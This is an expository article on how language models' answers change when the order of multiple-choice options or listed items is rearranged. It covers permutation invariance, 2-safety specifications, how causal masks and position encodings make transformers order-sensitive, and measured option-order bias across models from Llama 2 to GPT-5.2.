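# Sensitivity of language models to input order, and permutation-invariant designs

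## Permutations, invariance and requirements that compare two runs

A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It is order-sensitive if its output tends to change when someone rearranges input items whose order should not matter, such as the answer options of an exam question, a batch of search results or a list of job candidates. Most of the concepts for describing order sensitivity are older than language models and come from the mathematics of permutations and from computer security, where researchers had already worked out how to state requirements that no single run of a program can break by itself.

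Multiple-choice questions give the plainest case. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) tests Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released openly in 2023, on a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model chose the right answer when the options were in their original order and a wrong one when they were reversed. One question put to an old model proves little about models in general, but it does show a fault in this one. Detecting the fault requires no knowledge of the exam's subject, because if two replies to the same question name different options, at least one of them is wrong.

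### Invariance and equivariance

A permutation is a rearrangement of the items in a list. A list of n items has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of them, which makes 24 for four options, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Write x for the list and πx for the list after the permutation π has rearranged it. A function f is permutation invariant if

f(πx) = f(x) for every list x and every permutation π.

The sum of a column of numbers is invariant, since the total does not depend on the order of adding. A function is permutation equivariant if its output is itself a list, with one entry for each item, and

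f(πx) = πf(x) for every list x and every permutation π.

Doubling every number in a column is equivariant because shuffling the column first puts the doubled numbers in the same shuffled order. The rest of the prompt, including the question, stays fixed, and the notation omits it.

Whether to require invariance or equivariance depends on the form of the model's reply. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France with the options Budapest, Paris, Heidelberg and Zurich. If the options are labelled A to D in that order, the right reply is B. If the options are reversed and the letters stay in place, Paris is third and the right reply is C. A model that replies with a letter therefore has to change its reply when the options move. This is equivariance, because if the letter is written as a list of zeros with a one at the chosen place, reversing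 the options reverses the list, from (0, 1, 0, 0) for B to (0, 0, 1, 0) for C. A model that replies with the word "Paris" has to give the same reply for both orders, which is invariance.

Equivariance of the chosen position and invariance of the chosen text are the same requirement when the options all differ. Let f(x) be a list with a 1 at the chosen option and 0s elsewhere, and let g(x) be the text of that option. If f is equivariant, the 1 moves with its option, so g returns the same text after any shuffle. Conversely, if g is invariant and the options all differ, the 1 must move with its option, so f is equivariant. The same holds for a model that assigns probabilities to the letters instead of picking one.

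An evaluator who collects letters must therefore translate them back into options before comparing runs. Skipping that step can reverse the verdict. A model that always replies "A" gives the same letter under all 24 orderings and looks perfectly stable, although the city it names depends only on the order.

Both definitions assume that the items are exchangeable, meaning that under the specification their order should not affect the answer. An option such as "none of the above" does not meet this condition, so someone has to identify such cases before testing.

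### Requirements that one run cannot break

Most requirements on software concern one run at a time. For example, a log of one run is enough to show a breach of the rule "The system may not write to the network after reading a file". *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as a set of traces, where a trace is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in that set.

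Many security policies cannot be expressed as trace properties. Noninterference, for instance, requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Checking this requires comparing a trace with the one that would have occurred without the high-clearance commands. Clarkson and Schneider express such policies as hyperproperties, which are sets of sets of traces. A hyperproperty specifies which systems a policy permits, whereas a trace property specifies which runs are permitted.

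Some hyperproperties are easier to refute than others because a few finite traces are enough to show a violation. An ordinary safety property forbids some bad thing that happens within a finite stretch of a run and that nothing later can undo. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to hyperproperties by letting the bad thing be a finite set of finite traces. A requirement is k-safety if, whenever a system violates it, there are at most k finite beginnings of that system's runs such that every system that has runs with those same beginnings also violates it. Two runs are therefore always enough to demonstrate a violation of a 2-safety property.

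Order invariance of a deterministic model is a two-safety property, meaning that two runs are enough to show any violation. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines the trace of a feed-forward network as the inputs and outputs of all its layers. If the network is deterministic, its input fixes the whole trace, so we can describe a run by the pair (x, f(x)). If f is not invariant, then f(πx) ≠ f(x) for some list x and some permutation π, and the runs on x and πx together violate invariance. Any model that produces both runs fails, whatever it does on other inputs. A single run is never enough to show a violation. For any run with input x and output y, the constant function that returns y for every input produces the same run and is invariant.

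A tester can confirm order invariance for one question with four options by running all 24 orderings. But twenty retrieved documents have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and the requirement covers an unlimited number of lists. A cap on prompt length makes that number finite, but still too large to test in practice. Tests that find no violation therefore can't show that the requirement holds for all lists, and a guarantee has to come from an argument about how the model computes. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system running side by side. For order invariance, this means feeding x to one copy and πx to another, and proving that the two outputs never differ.

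*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to testing trained models. Its main example is a bank's credit model. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is a requirement on single runs. The requirement that an applicant who is denied a loan should still be denied it with a lower income is a 2-safety property, because checking it takes two runs. In the paper's specification language, Nomos, a user specifies how the second input is derived from the first and how the outputs must be related. The software then generates pairs of inputs and searches for one that breaks this relation, a technique called metamorphic testing. Across eight models, it found violations of 33 of the 52 specified properties, counting a property once for each model. Order invariance can be tested the same way, by making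 the second input a permutation of the first and requiring the outputs to agree. This needs no answer key, because the test only compares the two outputs.

Sampled text complicates the comparison. A chatbot does not usually return its single most probable continuation. The software around the network draws each next word at random according to the computed probabilities, so two runs on an identical prompt can differ, and a pair of different replies refutes nothing. The remedy is to state the requirement for the distribution instead of the draw. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the text y from the list x, and require

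p(y | πx) = p(y | x) for every text y, every list x and every π.

The network computes these probabilities deterministically, so this is again a 2-safety property for anyone who can see them. Someone who has only the replies must estimate them. If a model names Paris in 70% of replies under one ordering and 60% under another, detecting the gap with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 350 replies per ordering, by a standard sample-size calculation.

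Using the same random numbers in both runs takes less computation. Christakis and colleagues face a similar problem with a program that lands a simulated spacecraft whose engines behave randomly. They play ten games from each of two starting positions, give both games in a pair the same random seed, and require at least as many wins from the easier start, so the requirement covers 20 runs. The same method can be applied to text. If two orderings give the same probabilities at every step and the sampler uses the same random numbers, the replies are identical, so two different replies under a shared seed refute invariance. Two matching replies don't establish it, since different distributions can yield the same draw.

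Exact equality is also too strict for real hardware, because computers round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Egressy and Stühmer report that these errors accumulate so much in deep networks that they had to run their models, which are invariant in theory, at higher numerical precision to get identical results. Testers therefore allow the probabilities to differ by some small ε, and two runs are still enough to show that a model violates the requirement.

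### One swap and one rotation are enough, for all inputs

Programmers met the order problem in data processing before it appeared in language models. MapReduce, a framework for spreading a computation over many machines, passes lists of values to programs called reducers, and the order of each list depends on scheduling. *The Commutativity Problem of the MapReduce Framework* (Chen, Song and Wu, 2016) cites a Microsoft study in which 58% of 507 reducers were order-dependent. Programmers confirmed that five of these had subtle bugs as a result, even after months of code review and testing on real data. No algorithm can decide for every reducer whether its output depends on order, but Chen and colleagues design a restricted programming language for which one can. Their method uses a fact about permutations to reduce n! conditions to two.

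Let τ swap the first two items of a list and let ρ move the first item to the end. If f(τx) = f(x) and f(ρx) = f(x) for every list x, then f(πx) = f(x) for every permutation π.

The proof has two steps. First, swaps and rotations together can exchange any two neighbours. For example, suppose we want to exchange b and c in the list a, b, c, d. One rotation gives b, c, d, a. The swap gives c, b, d, a. Three more rotations give a, c, b, d. In general, to exchange the items in places i and i + 1, rotate i − 1 times, swap, and rotate n − i + 1 more times. Second, exchanges of neighbours can produce any ordering, just as repeatedly switching adjacent cards can sort a hand. So some sequence of swaps and rotations turns x into πx. Each swap or rotation leaves the output of f unchanged, because the two conditions hold for every list, including the intermediate ones.

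Combined with rotation, a swap of two items that are not neighbours does not always generate every ordering. *Generating the symmetric group with a transposition and a maximal length cycle*, from Math Counterexamples, proves that a swap of neighbours is always enough and that any swap works when the number of items is prime. It also gives a counterexample with four items, where the swap exchanges the first and third. If a and c start in places one and three, the swap and the rotation always leave them either in those places or in two and four. A function that depends only on which items are opposite each other is therefore unchanged by both operations, but can still change when a and b trade places.

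The two conditions must hold for every list. A tester who runs a four-option question in its original order, with the first two options swapped, and with the options rotated learns nothing about the other 21 orderings. Checking both conditions on every ordering of that question takes all 24 runs, so the argument saves no testing. It does reduce the work of proving invariance from a program's code or a network's structure, because there are only two cases to handle, however long the list.

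### Three strengths of the requirement

"The order should not matter" can mean at least three things, and published measurements do not all address the same one.

The strictest reading of invariance requires every possible reply to keep the same probability under every ordering. A weaker reading requires only that the most probable answer stay the same, though its probability may change. A model that gives Paris 90% under one ordering and 50% under another, with Heidelberg second at 30%, meets this requirement but not the strictest one. The difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, for example to send replies below 60% to a human. The weakest reading requires only that average accuracy over a set of questions stay the same under every ordering.

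Each reading implies the next weaker one. Equal distributions have the same most probable answer, and if no answer changes, the number of correct answers doesn't change either. The reverse implications fail, and two runs with equal accuracy can differ in many of their answers.

Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions under two orderings of their options. It gets questions 1 to 7 right under the first ordering and questions 4 to 10 right under the second. Its accuracy is 70% both times, but six of the ten results change, with questions 1 to 3 going from right to wrong and questions 8 to 10 from wrong to right.

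| Questions | First ordering | Second ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong |
| 4–7 | right | right |
| 8–10 | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The flip rate is the share of inputs whose answer changes under reordering. In the table, it is 60% even though accuracy is 70% in both runs. This is the highest flip rate possible at those accuracies, because at least four of the ten questions must be answered correctly in both runs. The accuracy spread is the gap between the best and the worst accuracy as the correct item moves through the positions. If a model scores 80% when the right option always comes first and 60% when it always comes last, with the other positions in between, the spread is 20 points.

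Flip rate and spread therefore measure different things, though the spread sets a minimum for the flip rate. If accuracy differs by 20 points between two arrangements, at least 20% of the answers must have changed. But the flip rate can be high even when the spread is small. A wrong answer can also change to another wrong answer, which raises the flip rate without changing accuracy. This does not happen in the table, because no question is answered wrong both times. For sampled replies, a flip rate means little unless one knows how often the answer changes between two runs with the same ordering, so a careful tester measures that first.

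Egressy and Stühmer use two scores that show the difference. Random-order accuracy is the average over the orderings. Adversarial-order accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every ordering tested. In the example, these are 70% and 40%. The 70% may be the relevant figure for an exam score, but the 40% is closer to what someone can rely on when asking one question once, with the options in whatever order they arrive.

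Only the two stricter readings are 2-safety properties. The reading based on average accuracy resembles another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, the requirement that a system's mean response time over all runs stay below one second. No finite set of slow responses can refute that requirement, because enough quick responses could still bring the mean down. Similarly, no finite set of wrong answers can show that accuracy over an unlimited stream of questions depends on order. On a fixed test of m questions, 2m runs are enough to show whether accuracy depends on order, but only for that test.

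### How order enters a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Budapest" might become "Buda" and "pest"). Each token becomes a vector, a list of d numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors. In each layer, attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the tokens it can attend to, and a further step then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector of the last token in the prompt.

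To write attention as a formula, stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Training produces three weight matrices, Q, K and V (for query, key and value), and one layer of attention computes

Z = XQ(XK)ᵀ / √d,  A = softmax(Z),  output = AXV.

Z(i, j) is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so the weights in every row of A are positive and add up to one.

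These formulas do not use the order of the rows, and Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) give a short proof in *Position Information in Transformers* that attention in this plain form is equivariant. Reordering the tokens means replacing X by PX, where P is a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that rearranges rows. The scores become PXQ(PXK)ᵀ / √d = PZPᵀ, the old scores with rows and columns rearranged in the same way. Softmax works row by row, and rearranging a row does not change its sum, so the weights become PAPᵀ. The output is then PAPᵀPXV. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAXV, the old output with its rows rearranged. The remaining steps of a layer treat each token separately, so they preserve this property, as does stacking layers. Dufter and colleagues call it invariance, but under the definitions above it is equivariance.

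Next-word probabilities are invariant to any reordering that leaves the final token in place, because the model computes them from that token's output vector, which does not change. Plain attention therefore treats a prompt as a bag of words, in which "the cat chases the dog" and "the dog chases the cat" are the same input. A language model needs word order, so designers add it in two ways.

One is the causal mask. An attention mask is a table M of ones and zeros, with M(i, j) = 1 if token i may draw on token j, and softmax leaves out the pairs with a zero. Models that generate text use a causal mask, which allows only j ≤ i, so that no token draws on later ones. The proof above now works only if rearranging the tokens leaves the mask unchanged, that is, M = PMPᵀ. Row i of the causal mask contains i ones, so no two rows have the same number, and the equation holds only for the permutation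 that moves nothing.

A small example shows how the causal mask makes the output depend on input order. Let each token be a single number, with a = 0, b = 6 and a final token c = 0, and let each layer replace every token with the average of the tokens it can attend to, including itself. With the causal mask and the order a, b, c, the first layer gives 0, 3 and 2, and the second gives the final token the value (0 + 3 + 2) / 3 = 5/3. With the order b, a, c, the first layer gives 6, 3 and 2, and the second gives the final token the value 11/3. After the first layer, the final token is 2 in both cases because it averages the same three numbers. The earlier tokens' values depend on what came before them, and this difference reaches the final token in the second layer. Without the mask, every token is 2 after the first layer and stays 2, whatever the order. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof by Kazemnejad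 and colleagues that the causal mask alone, with no other position signal, is enough to reconstruct the input order completely.

The other device is position encoding, which marks where each token stands. The original transformer and the early language model GPT-2 use absolute encoding, which adds to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on the token's position. If E is the matrix of these position vectors, the network starts from X + E. After a permutation P it starts from PX + E, whereas equivariance would need PX + PE. The two are equal only if each token's old and new positions share the same vector, and then the vectors would not distinguish those positions.

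Rotary encoding, which Llama 2 and many later models use, instead encodes position within the attention scores. It splits each query vector (a row of XQ) and each key vector (a row of XK) into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in the plane. It then rotates the arrows of the token at position i by iθ, with a different θ for each pair. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotating one by iθ and the other by jθ changes that angle by (i − j)θ, so the score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. Shifting the whole prompt by ten places therefore leaves the scores unchanged, but reordering the options changes them. If every option takes three tokens, for example, reversing the list of four cities brings "Paris" three tokens closer to the end of the prompt, and every angle between it and the final token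 shifts by 3θ.

In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) describe position encoding in a way that reconciles it with the proof. Attention still works on a set, and each member pairs a content with a position. Reordering these pairs has no effect, but shuffling the answer options pairs the contents with new positions and so produces a different set.

Order can also enter through the text itself, because option labels such as "A." are tokens too. After a reversal, the prompt contains "A. Zurich" where it had "A. Budapest". A pure bag of words would be unchanged, since the same letters and cities are present, but a network that reads the tokens inside each option in order would receive different options, even if it ignored the order of the options. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from the prompts of one of their datasets for this reason.

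Deleting the causal mask and the position encoding would make a model ignore the order of the options, but it would also make the model ignore the order of the tokens in the question. Order matters within an option too, because an option is usually several tokens long and "Buda" must still come before "pest". Reordering options moves whole blocks of tokens, so exchangeable items need a network that keeps the order inside each block and ignores the order of the blocks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues attempt this by altering the mask and the position numbers of models that others have already trained.

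## Reordering the options of a multiple-choice exam

Multiple-choice exams are convenient for measuring order sensitivity because the benchmarks come with answer keys and four options have only 24 orderings. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. They used five-option commonsense questions from the CSQA benchmark, four-option questions from three MMLU subjects, and three-option logic puzzles. They used the answer key to look for the orderings of each question that most hurt and most helped the model, then computed accuracy over the whole set with each.

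| Accuracy, % | GPT-4: original | worst | best | InstructGPT: original | worst | best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (5 options) | 84.3 | 71.7 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 91.4 |
| Logic puzzles (3) | 92.3 | 84.2 | 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 | 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra (4) | 57.0 | 27.0 | 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 | 72.0 |
| High-school chemistry (4) | 71.9 | 48.3 | 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 | 82.8 |
| Professional law (4) | 66.1 | 53.4 | 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 | 74.3 |

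The "worst" columns give the share of questions the model got right under every ordering tried, and the "best" columns give the share it got right under at least one. So GPT-4 changed its answer on at least 53% of the algebra questions, and InstructGPT on at least 70%.

Gaps of this size need careful interpretation. A program that made a new random guess for each of the 24 orderings would be right at least once on 99.9% of four-option questions and right every time on almost none. Its gap would be close to 100 points, although it has no preference for any position or letter. A large gap therefore reflects both that the model does not know the answer and that the order affects which option it picks instead.

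Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order sensitivity arises only when a model has narrowed the options to two or three and their arrangement then affects which one it picks. As evidence, they report that the sensitivity gap rises with the error rate across benchmarks, and that more than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive were also sensitive for InstructGPT. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models replied "yes" for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This figure would be more informative alongside the rate for questions whose answers did not change. Order mattered most when the two leading candidates were in the first and last places, and least when they were side by side. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only a little, and mainly where it also raised accuracy.

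### Letters or places

In those prompts the letters always ran in alphabetical order, so a preference for the first option looks the same as a preference for the letter A. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two, using 20 models and three benchmarks: MMLU, CSQA and ARC, a set of school science questions.

The first test moved every correct answer to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original arrangement, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every one was D. GPT-3.5-turbo, then the commercial model behind ChatGPT, scored highest when every correct answer was C (74.2%) and lowest when every one was D (60.9%). Llama-30B trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 14 points in the original arrangement but beat it by three when every correct answer was A.

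Zheng and colleagues measure the bias by computing a model's recall for each letter, which is the share of questions the model gets right among those where that letter is the correct answer. They then take the standard deviation of the recalls, which is near zero for a model with no preference because its recalls are roughly equal. Counting how often a model picks each letter would be simpler, but that count also depends on how often each letter is correct in the test.

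Two changes to the prompt then pull letters and places apart. In one, the options carry the usual letters in a scrambled sequence, such as B, D, A, C, so that any letter can stand at any place. If the imbalance between letters survives, place cannot be the reason. In the other, the options carry no letters at all, and the model has to reply with the text of an option. Whatever imbalance remains must come from place. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo, together with two attempts to fix the problem by prompting, were:

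| Prompt | MMLU imbalance | MMLU accuracy | ARC imbalance | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters scrambled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Instruction to weigh options fairly | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

Scrambling the letters barely changed the imbalance and removing them nearly eliminated it, so for this model most of the effect is label bias. This holds only partly for other models. Without letters, the imbalance was marginal in Llama-13B but still pronounced in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two of the three benchmarks, which Zheng and colleagues took as a sign that label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling out. Removing the letters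 also changes how the model's answer is determined. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probability of each option's text, adjusted for length, and this usually lowered accuracy.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, dispute a related test in which each option moves together with its letter. They repeated it on 11 models and found that the change in imbalance varied too much between models to rule out position bias. They also replaced A to D with other symbols, including rare characters that have no natural order. Accuracy fell in every model and the imbalance grew in most, so using neutral labels does not easily solve the problem.

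### Dividing out the preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues propose a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is a product of two factors: a fixed preference for the letter, and the model's belief in the option that stands beside it. For a question with n options in the ordering π,

P(letter i | π) = prior(i) × belief(option beside letter i) / Z(π),

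where Z(π) makes the probabilities add up to one. To find the prior, run the question in its n rotations, so that every option stands beside every letter exactly once. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over the rotations. The belief terms now contribute the same amount to every letter, because each letter has met every option, and the Z terms do not depend on the letter at all. What differs between letters is log prior(i), so applying softmax to the averaged logarithms gives the prior. This step needs no answer key.

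Suppose a model gives option X a probability of 0.6 and option Y 0.4 based on their content, but favours the letter A over B by 0.7 to 0.3. With X at A, multiplying the content and letter probabilities gives 0.42 for X and 0.12 for Y, so A gets a probability of 0.78. With Y at A, the products are 0.28 for Y and 0.18 for X, and A still gets 0.61. The model answers "A" both times, so its choice changes from X to Y. Averaging each letter's log probability over the two orderings recovers the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. Dividing the second run's probabilities by these values gives 0.61/0.7 = 0.87 for Y and 0.39/0.3 = 1.30 for X, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The corrected model picks X in both orderings.

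Running every question in n rotations would multiply the computation by n. PriDe does this only for a small sample, typically 5% of the questions, and averages the resulting priors. It then runs each remaining question once and divides the option probabilities by that average. With four options, this takes about 15% more computation than running without correction. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were far apart. The correction mostly changed answers the model had given with low confidence.

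If the assumption held exactly and the prior were exact, the corrected probabilities would be the same under every ordering, so PriDe can also be used to test the theory behind it.

### The worst ordering of each question

In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023) count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every ordering of the options. By this criterion, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.8% to 40.4%. For the Llama 2 models, they also report accuracy with the correct answer fixed at each letter in turn, and accuracy when a model has to be right in all four rotations of the options.

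| MMLU accuracy, % | Original order | Correct answer fixed at one letter (lowest to highest) | Right in all 4 rotations | Right in all 24 orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.9 | 30.7–60.0 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.2 | 36.2–59.1 | 35.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.7 | 62.4–67.5 | 48.2 | 33.2 |

The 70B row matters most for interpreting later work. The model's accuracy spread is only five points, yet it answers almost half of the questions it normally gets right incorrectly under at least one other ordering, which can differ from question to question.

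The 25% expected from guessing is the wrong baseline for the results of Zong and colleagues, who stress that many models fall below it. A model that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right on all 24 orderings. The same objection applies to the gaps in the 2023 study of GPT-4. Zong and colleagues' two-option results are more informative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama 2 7B fell from 61.8% to 8.2%. With two options, a model that is right before a swap and wrong after it has chosen the same letter twice, so Llama 2 7B kept the same letter on at least 53.6% of the questions, regardless of which answer the letter stood for.

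The effect of option order differs from question to question, so no single correction per letter can undo it. PriDe removes a model's fixed preference for particular letters or positions, but with it Llama 2 13B still got only 19.3% of questions right under every ordering, against 18.3% without it. The other three models that Zong and colleagues tried gained about as little. This is better evidence than their argument that such a preference cannot explain the collapse because Llama 2 7B scores above 25% wherever the correct answer is placed. A fixed preference does most damage when the correct answer has the least favoured letter and its closest rival has the most favoured one, and averages over rivals do not show how often that happens.

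At least one of the paper's figures for MPT-7B is unsound. The model scores 0.8% when the correct answer is always A but 3.5% when it must answer correctly under every ordering, which is impossible if both figures come from the same setup. The table's Llama 2 rows are consistent with one another.

Moving only wrong options can also change a model's answers. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and ChatGLM-6B on two Chinese and two English datasets, keeping the correct answer at D and swapping the first two options. The distribution of answers shifted significantly in ten of the twelve model-dataset pairs. On simple mathematics questions, GPT-3.5-turbo's distribution changed even though it scored 59.7% both before and after the swap. The test used treats one run's counts as exact, which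 overstates significance, and two or three of the ten results would probably not be significant under a stricter test.

Much of this evidence comes from the probability the model gives to each letter as the first token of its reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects that people who use a chatbot read the text it writes, and that earlier robustness studies had not checked whether written answers are equally sensitive. According to its subtitle, instruction-tuned models are "More Robust Multiple Choice Selectors than You Think". The objection has less force against Zheng and colleagues' work on GPT-3.5-turbo, where they scored generated replies, but it applies to their work on open models and to the study by Zong and colleagues.

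### What reordering does to a leaderboard

People often choose between models by their rank on a benchmark. Alzahrani and colleagues took three MMLU subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts), hand-edited the questions whose options referred to one another, and shuffled the options for 11 models. Yi-6B lost 8.3 points and fell from third place to ninth, while Llama 2 13B Chat gained six points. The top two models kept their places.

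The paper reports an agreement of 0.564 between the old and new rankings, on a scale from 0 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, and counts anything up to 0.75 as a major shift. The figure appears to be on the wrong scale. By the paper's printed accuracies, 12 of the 55 pairs of models trade places, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.564 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 0.78 on the paper's own scale, just above its cutoff for a major shift. With only about 300 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is close to three points, and six of the models finish within five points of each other. Reordering clearly moved Yi-6B, but much of the movement in the middle of the table is between models whose accuracies are too close to rank reliably. The paper's headline of shifts "up to 8 positions" also covers other changes, such as new answer symbols and scoring methods.

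### Models of 2026

These studies tested models from 2022 to 2024. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested eight newer ones: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training); DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4; and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They ran all 14,042 MMLU questions four times, with the correct answer at A, then B, C and D. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the design measures label bias and position bias together. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning, with zero or five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy spread in points.

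| Spread on English MMLU | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
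| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale and reasoning both reduce the bias, but the table supports reasoning more firmly than scale. Reasoning without examples lowered the spread in six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2 unchanged and raised it in DeepSeek-V3.2. When the models answer directly without examples, Qwen3-235B has a larger spread than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger one than its smaller predecessor. Worked examples can increase the spread, which reaches 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2 is an exception in the last column, where its spread of 8.1 points is the largest of all eight models.

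For four other languages Li and colleagues used a translated version of MMLU, with 1,425 questions per language and step-by-step reasoning without examples.

| Spread, by language | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
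| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Most spreads are larger outside English, and some are isolated spikes, such as Qwen3-32B in Arabic and GPT-5.2 in Chinese. Li and colleagues do not explain GPT-5.2's 20.8-point spread. Its other spreads in this table are between 3.6 and 6.0, so the cause could be the model or the way the scoring handled its Chinese replies. Only DeepSeek-V4 stays below four points in every language.

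Their strongest claim is that thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are "nearly immune" to position bias. The evidence for this on exam questions comes from only two models, both from DeepSeek, and is presented as curves without a table of spreads. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V4 had a spread of only 1.5 points in English, so there was little bias to remove, and its accuracy fell when thinking was on. DeepSeek-V3.2 is therefore the only model in which thinking visibly evened out accuracy across the answer letters. A parallel test with documents in place of options gave similar results for the same two models. GPT-5.2 ran without thinking, so its spreads of 8.1 and 20.8 points don't refute the claim, but they do show that a strong model can reason step by step and still have a large spread.

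The claim also concerns accuracy by position, which is a poor guide to how often a model changes its answer to a single question. Llama 2 70B, with its five-point spread, is an example. High accuracy leaves newer models less room to flip, but a model that scores about 90% with a spread of 1.5 points could still have a flip rate as low as 2% or as high as nearly 20%. Li and colleagues ran each question four times, so they could settle this by counting how many answers changed.

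### Counting flips in small option-choosing models

Two papers from November 2026 count flips in a different kind of system, called a decision model. It reads a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing any text. Developers use decision models as fast components, for instance to route a customer's message or pick the next tool for an AI agent, and often nobody reviews the choice.

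Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models: eight open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API. This is the stronger of the two papers because it uses established benchmarks and reports both accuracy in the worst ordering and how often two orderings of the same question produce different answers. Across seven benchmarks, the answers differed 5.9% of the time for d3-mini, a model with 4.5 billion parameters, and 17.7% of the time for the similar-sized Kev 4B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, every model lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of its average accuracy when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every ordering tested.

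Liu and colleagues also report that the problem grows with the number of options. OpenAI's model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when it chose among 4 customer intents and 44.2% when it chose among 151. Part of that drop comes from the method, which tests as many orderings as there are options. A model that errs at random in 2% of orderings would get all 4 right 92% of the time, but all 151 right only 5% of the time. The effect is easier to interpret over a chain of decisions. On multi-step web tasks, nine of the ten models were more likely than not to take a different path by the tenth step when the options were reordered.

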